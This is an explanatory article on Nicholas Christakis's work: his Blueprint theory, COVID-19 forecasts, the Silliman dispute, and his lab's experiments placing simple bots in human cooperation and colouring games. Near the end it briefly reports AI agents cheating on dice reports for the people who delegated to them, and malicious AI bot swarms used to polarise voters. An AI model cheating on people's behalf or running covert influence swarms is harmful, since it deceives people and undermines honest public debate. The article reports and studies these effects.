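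A critic could press the point using *Evolving society*, the anthropologist Fuentes's (2019) review of three books on human societies, including Christakis's. Fuentes objected to Mark Moffett's book because history, politics and institutions seemed to him to contradict evolved xenophobia as an explanation of slavery and racism. He did not aim this objection at Christakis, who, he noted, thinks we are predisposed to be good even to people outside our own group. But if institutions can explain so much of our cruelty, they may also explain much of our cooperation.

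A more familiar objection is to the book's optimism. In a reader's review of *Blueprint*, pekrau (2019) complains that the theory doesn't explain why people also wage war and form oppressive societies. The complaint is a little unfair, because the review lists only six of the eight capacities and leaves out preference for one's own group, which can help explain both. Christakis's main answer is that the benefits of living together must have outweighed the harms. If our ancestors had mostly met with violence and deceit when they approached each other, they would have done better to live apart, and selection would have favoured people who did.

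This is a good argument that cooperation was beneficial on balance, but we can infer little from it about how people treat outsiders. A species could do well by living in groups even if its members were kind to their own group and vicious to others. The case for an evolved basis seems stronger for some of the eight than for others. Love for offspring and lasting bonds appear in other social mammals. Mild hierarchy is found in many forager societies, but much of recorded history consists of kingdoms, empires and slavery, so it is either not universal or easy to override.

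### A forecast of the pandemic

Christakis has applied his research on social networks to epidemics. During the 2009 flu pandemic, he and Fowler followed 744 Harvard students, some picked at random and others named as friends by the random group. The flu reached the friends, who tend to be better connected, about two weeks earlier than the random group. In early 2020, Christakis and colleagues in China used phone records to count some 11 million trips out of or through Wuhan, and these counts closely predicted where in China infections would appear.

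Christakis published *Apollo's Arrow*, his book on COVID-19, in October 2020, a few weeks before results came out from the first large vaccine trials. He used the history of earlier plagues to forecast three periods. The acute period would last until about 2022, when infection or vaccination would have produced herd immunity, meaning that too few people could still catch the virus for it to keep spreading widely. Recovery from the social and economic damage would then take until about 2024. After that, he expected something like the 1920s, with people seeking out company and spending their savings.

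He got the length of the acute period about right. COVID-19 killed more than 400,000 Americans in 2021, fewer than 200,000 in 2022 and about 50,000 in 2023, and the World Health Organization ended its global emergency in May 2023. His forecast was better than it may now seem, since many people in 2020 hoped for a much quicker end. He was less accurate about how the acute period would end. Herd immunity in the usual sense never arrived, because new variants kept infecting people who had already been infected or vaccinated. Instead, infections became less deadly as more people acquired some immunity.

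The United States had regained the jobs it lost in the pandemic by the summer of 2022, well before the date he predicted for recovery, but American schoolchildren's reading and mathematics scores in 2024 were still below those of 2019. His forecast of a new 1920s is harder to judge because he did not say what would prove it wrong. Americans were already saving less of their income in 2022 than before the pandemic, so if there was a burst of spending, it began before 2024.

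### The Silliman dispute

In 2015 Christakis became head of Silliman College, one of Yale's undergraduate residences, with his wife, Erika, as associate head. That October a committee of administrators emailed undergraduates, urging them to avoid Halloween costumes that might offend. Erika Christakis then wrote to Silliman's students to ask whether they wanted administrators to guide them on what to wear. She passed on her husband's advice that anyone who disliked a costume could look away, or tell the wearer and talk about it. Protesting students objected that this left the people insulted by a costume to confront and educate the wearer, and some asked Yale's president to remove the couple from Silliman. The protests soon widened to what students called a broader culture of racism, according to NAICU's *Once at Center of Yale Protests, Professor Wins the School's Highest Honor* (2018). The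 couple's defenders, including 91 faculty members who signed a letter, answered that supporting free expression is different from supporting what people express, and that the couple would have found many of the same costumes offensive. Other students took her email as a sign of confidence in their ability to settle such things among themselves. Christakis left the Silliman post at the end of the academic year in 2016 and remained a professor.

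He has since become a public advocate of free expression. In April 2020 he criticised hospitals and medical schools for trying to silence staff who spoke about problems in the pandemic response. That July he was one of 153 people who signed "A Letter on Justice and Open Debate", an open letter in *Harper's Magazine*. In 2021 he joined the advisory council of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which campaigns for free speech, and in 2022 he joined that of Heterodox Academy, which promotes open debate in universities. The foundation gave him an award for this work in 2023.

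### Honours

The National Academy of Medicine, then called the Institute of Medicine, elected Christakis in 2006, when he was best known for his research on dying and the widowhood effect. *Time* put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in 2009, two years after the obesity study. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2017. In 2018 Yale made him a Sterling Professor, its highest faculty rank, although the Yale Daily News called him "a divisive figure at Yale" when it reported the appointment. Spielman, who had started the network institute with him, received the same title at the same time (Yale Alumni Magazine, *School Notes*, 2018). The National Academy of Sciences elected Christakis in 2024.

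## How did the lab come to study bots, and what did it find?

Christakis's lab ran online games in which it put paid strangers into small networks and watched whether they cooperated. These games led him to study bots, the software agents that his lab adds to human groups. The bots in its best-known experiments followed a few fixed rules and could not talk.

The early games involved only human players. In one that Christakis described to Longreads, strangers played a public-goods game, and about two-thirds cooperated at first. But generous players stuck with selfish partners could protect themselves only by becoming selfish too, and by the end "everyone is a jerk to everyone else". He reversed this by letting players change some of their partners after each round. Other experiments the Human Nature Lab lists from 2013 to 2015 examined whether fixed networks can keep cooperation stable, and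 what happens when players can see each other's wealth.

The lab ran these games on Breadboard, its own software, which lets people play together in a web browser. Hirokazu Shirado, Christakis's main collaborator on bots, researched human–robot interaction at Sony before he took a doctorate in sociology at Yale, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Hirokazu Shirado*, and now teaches computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Interdisciplinary Case Study*, wrote that they had worked together since 2011. Shirado told the lab's software engineers, chiefly Mark McKnight, what Breadboard needed to do, and Christakis contributed theory from the social sciences and biology. The two men wanted to know whether artificial intelligence could help groups of people work together, as it already helped individuals such as doctors.

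### Three bots in a colouring game

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether a little randomness helps a group coordinate. They recruited 4,000 people for 230 games, each played on a network of 20 positions. Every player chose green, orange or purple and could switch at any time. The group won when no two neighbours had the same colour. Players saw only their own colour and their neighbours', and their bonus shrank to nothing over five minutes. Nobody could profit at the others' expense, so the only difficulty was coordination.

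Groups still got stuck. Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbours and both are green. Each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one, so neither can gain by switching. Ana's orange neighbour, Cal, has no conflict, because his only other neighbour, Dee, is purple. The group can escape if Cal makes a "wrong" move:

1. Cal switches to purple and clashes with Dee. There are now two conflicts instead of one.
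2. Ana no longer has an orange neighbour, so she switches to orange, which ends her conflict with Ben.
3. Cal no longer has a green neighbour, so he switches to green, which ends his conflict with Dee.

A player who only tried to reduce conflicts would not take the first step, so Shirado and Christakis built bots that sometimes would. In most of the games, three bots took the places of three human players. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose the colour least common among its neighbours or, with a probability of 0, 10 or 30 per cent, a random colour. The bots took the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones, which made nine combinations, with 20 games each. The table gives the number of games solved and the median time, counting an unsolved game as 300 seconds.

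| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best connected | 12 of 20; 170.6 s | 17 of 20; 103.1 s | 10 of 20; 298.1 s |
| Random | 9 of 20; 300.0 s | 11 of 20; 269.1 s | 10 of 20; 297.3 s |
| Least connected | 10 of 20; 267.2 s | 13 of 20; 159.3 s | 14 of 20; 70.6 s |

People playing without bots solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Only groups with well-connected bots and 10 per cent noise did significantly better (P = 0.015). The other eight combinations did not differ significantly from the games without bots. Among these, groups with the least-connected bots and 30 per cent noise had a lower median still, but left six games unsolved.

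With nine comparisons, a result this strong would turn up by chance about one time in eight even if none of the bots had any effect. Chance is a less likely explanation here because an overall test found differences among the conditions (P = 0.024), and the result got stronger when Shirado and Christakis accounted for how hard each network was to colour (P = 0.005). But the result rests on 20 games, so the exact amount of noise is less certain than the general idea.

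The well-connected bots worked partly by changing how people played. Without noise, they reduced the number of conflicts but made the deadlocks last longer. With 30 per cent noise, they shortened the deadlocks but created too many new conflicts. With 10 per cent noise, they reduced the number of conflicts and shortened the deadlocks. The best-connected people then made more "wrong" moves and people at the edges of the network made fewer, and deadlocks shortened even between people with no tie to a bot. The noisier the bots were, the less satisfied their neighbours felt.

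In another condition, Shirado and Christakis worked out a full solution in advance and fixed three well-connected positions at the right colours. Those groups solved 18 of 20 games, which was not significantly different from the result for groups with slightly noisy bots, even though the bots saw only their own neighbours.

A follow-up with 340 more people tested whether the bots had to be secret by marking on screen which neighbours were bots. The typical game took 153.4 seconds instead of 103.1, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.435). With only 20 games of each kind, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real slowdown. One player afterwards described repeatedly changing colour to give the bots room to resolve their other conflicts.

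### Bots that changed who played with whom

Everyone wanted the same outcome in the colouring game, but Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used a public-goods game in which players could earn more by being selfish. In 64 groups of 16, 1,024 people played for 30 rounds. To cooperate, a player paid 5 cents per neighbour, and each neighbour received 10 cents. Players had to cooperate with all their neighbours or none. In each round, 5 per cent of the pairs got a chance to make or break a tie.

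In most conditions every player also had one bot as a neighbour. Some bots cooperated every time, and others played tit-for-tat, copying what the neighbour did in the previous round. Neither kind stopped cooperation from declining. Three other kinds always cooperated and also offered their neighbours extra chances to change partners, which people could refuse.

| What the bots offered | Cooperating in first round | Cooperating in last round |
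|---|---|---|
| No bots in the group | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A tie to make or break, chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to drop a selfish neighbour | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The payoffs help to explain this. A player with five neighbours, two of them cooperators, pays 25 cents to cooperate and gets 20 back. If the player drops a selfish neighbour, cooperating costs 20 cents and the player breaks even. Introductions to cooperators had the opposite effect, because they let selfish players attach themselves to generous ones, who then had more neighbours to pay for. Still, those groups ended up cooperating about as much as groups without bots.

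Random offers alone kept cooperation steady, so much of the benefit came from having more chances to change partners. Offering people a way to drop selfish neighbours added about 11 percentage points to the final level. The rise of 19 points slightly overstates the effect, since those groups happened to start low, but they finished well above the average starting level of 68.2 per cent. The result also held when players knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

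Shirado and Christakis then tried a single bot with five ties. The bot cut ties with selfish neighbours and formed ties with cooperators. It offered a cooperative neighbour the chance to drop a selfish partner or, if the neighbour had none, to meet another cooperator. Cooperation was higher than in groups without a bot. Introductions eventually made up more than half of the bot's actions, and they worked here because the bot made them only for cooperators with no selfish partners.

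Shirado and Christakis call dropping selfish players "decentralized ostracism". Some of those players became less selfish, and by the last round people had about as many ties as in groups without bots. But the researchers acknowledged that a bot that encourages like-minded people to cluster could also encourage groupthink.

In 2024, Ueshima, Jones and Christakis did another study of this kind, using simple bots to help groups search for words.

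### Social spillovers

In both experiments, the bots changed how people treated each other. Christakis calls this a "social spillover", and it can reach people who never dealt with the machine. In *How AI Will Rewire Us*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Christakis (2019) argued that inventions such as the printing press and the telephone left the social suite intact, but that machines that look and act like people might alter it, because they could change how kind or loving we are to each other.

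His everyday example is the voice assistant, which obeys rude commands, so children may learn to speak rudely to people. He offered no data on this, but his lab has studied similar effects with robots and cars.

In a robot study published in 2020 and led by Margaret Traeger, three people and a small humanoid robot sat around a table and used tablets to lay railway track in a virtual world. In some groups, the robot sometimes made mistakes and admitted them. Christakis reported that people in these groups laughed together more and consoled teammates who slipped up, compared with groups whose robot made only bland remarks. He told The Creative Process that the robot sometimes told corny jokes too, so the humour may have contributed as much as the confessions.

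Christakis (2023), in *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI*, an essay for *The Economist*, described experiments led by Shirado. People played repeated games of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and somebody has to swerve. Those who had been able to leave the swerving to the car were later less likely to take turns giving way, and they crashed more often once they drove without help. This is good evidence for a spillover, because the effect continued after the automated help was gone.

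Christakis also cited experiments by Iyad Rahwan's group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which people rolled dice and reported the result. About 5 per cent were dishonest when they did the task alone, and 88 per cent when they could delegate it to an AI agent able to cheat for them. Other researchers have since tested directly, with 4,171 people, whether the effects of playing with bots carry over to dealings with humans. Those who had played with an uncooperative bot later cooperated less with a new human partner, while bots that played tit-for-tat encouraged cooperation.

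In 2019 Christakis compared spillovers to pollution and second-hand smoke, where society may step in because one person's actions affect others. He pointed out that cars have brake lights largely for the sake of the people behind. By 2023 he was asking governments, at a minimum, to evaluate more closely whether AI systems fit human social interests and to provide for more safety testing. He didn't specify what a system would have to do to pass. The driving experiment suggests one possible test, measuring how people treat each other before they use a system and again after it is switched off.

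### The missing free-riding bots

Christakis wrote in both essays that adding "just a few bots" that took from others and gave nothing could make a whole group selfish, until people stopped cooperating altogether. In *The Economist*, he said the experiment had 1,024 people in 64 groups, the same size as the 2020 study.

That study had no free-riding bots. According to the supplement to *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, every bot always cooperated except those that played tit-for-tat. Shirado (2020) describes the same conditions in *Bot Cooperation Experiment Dataset*. The study had eight conditions with eight groups each, which accounts for all 64 groups.

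Christakis may have had another experiment in mind. In *The Atlantic* he mentioned "several thousand subjects" who could give away part of their money, whereas players in 2020 could only cooperate fully or not at all. No title in the lab's lists of papers on AI and cooperation points to such an experiment, but it could be unpublished or be part of a paper on something else. He may also have confused the bot experiments with his early games among people, which also began with two-thirds cooperating and ended with "jerks". Selfish bots probably do make people less generous, as the experiments with 4,171 people suggest, but the claim that a few of them can end cooperation altogether needs a published source.

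Two other statements in the essays go beyond the results. Christakis wrote in *The Economist* that cooperative artificial partners made people kinder, but in the 2020 study bots that only cooperated made no material difference. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that groups with mistake-prone bots "consistently outperformed" groups with error-free ones, but in the colouring game, groups with well-connected bots solved fewer games when the bots had 30 per cent noise than when they had none.

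### From simple bots to language models

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation*, used mathematics and simulation to ask how many bots a group should have. Their simulated people tend to copy neighbours who are doing well, and the bots sit at random positions. Some bots reward cooperators and punish defectors, much like tit-for-tat. For these, the smallest share of bots that makes cooperation more common than selfishness in the long run is:

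minimum share = (*k* × *c*/*b* − 1) / (*k* − 1)

Here *k* is the number of neighbours each person has, *c* is the cost of helping one neighbour and *b* is the benefit to that neighbour. With four neighbours and a cost of half the benefit, a third of the network must be bots. Neutral bots, which do nothing, can also help, because they leave each person with fewer human neighbours who could exploit them. In the same example, they would have to make up two-thirds of the network.

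Adding bots helps only up to a point. Too many bots separate cooperators from each other and block the ties through which selfish people might learn to cooperate. In the main simulations, the best share of bots was between 40 and 50 per cent, far higher than in the colouring game, where bots held three of the 20 positions.

The formula may explain why the tit-for-tat bots failed in 2020. A bot was one of about 5.4 neighbours in those groups, or 18 per cent, which is below the minimum of about 39 per cent that the formula gives when helping costs half the benefit. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes a fixed network, and the players in 2020 could change their ties.

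Fu and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models controlled the bots, and again found a minimum share of bots and a best one. The other members of the network were still simulated, so this is not evidence about how people respond to language models. Real conversation could change the results a good deal, because a language model can argue with people, while a bot in the colouring game could influence them only through its colour. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues on persuading voters through dialogues with AI. The lab's experiments give good reason to expect that a language model in a group will affect how its human members treat each other, but they don't establish how many models to add or how often those models should make mistakes.

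Christakis has also written about how people could use such systems to do harm. In January 2026 he and 21 co-authors, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa, published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an opinion article in *Science*. He had raised a similar worry in *The Atlantic* in 2019, citing a study of 5.7 million Twitter users before the 2016 American election. People had retweeted malicious Russian accounts, some of them run by bots, much as they retweeted ordinary ones. Christakis concluded that the bots had helped to polarise the electorate, but retweets show only what people passed on, and many of those people may already have held the views they shared.
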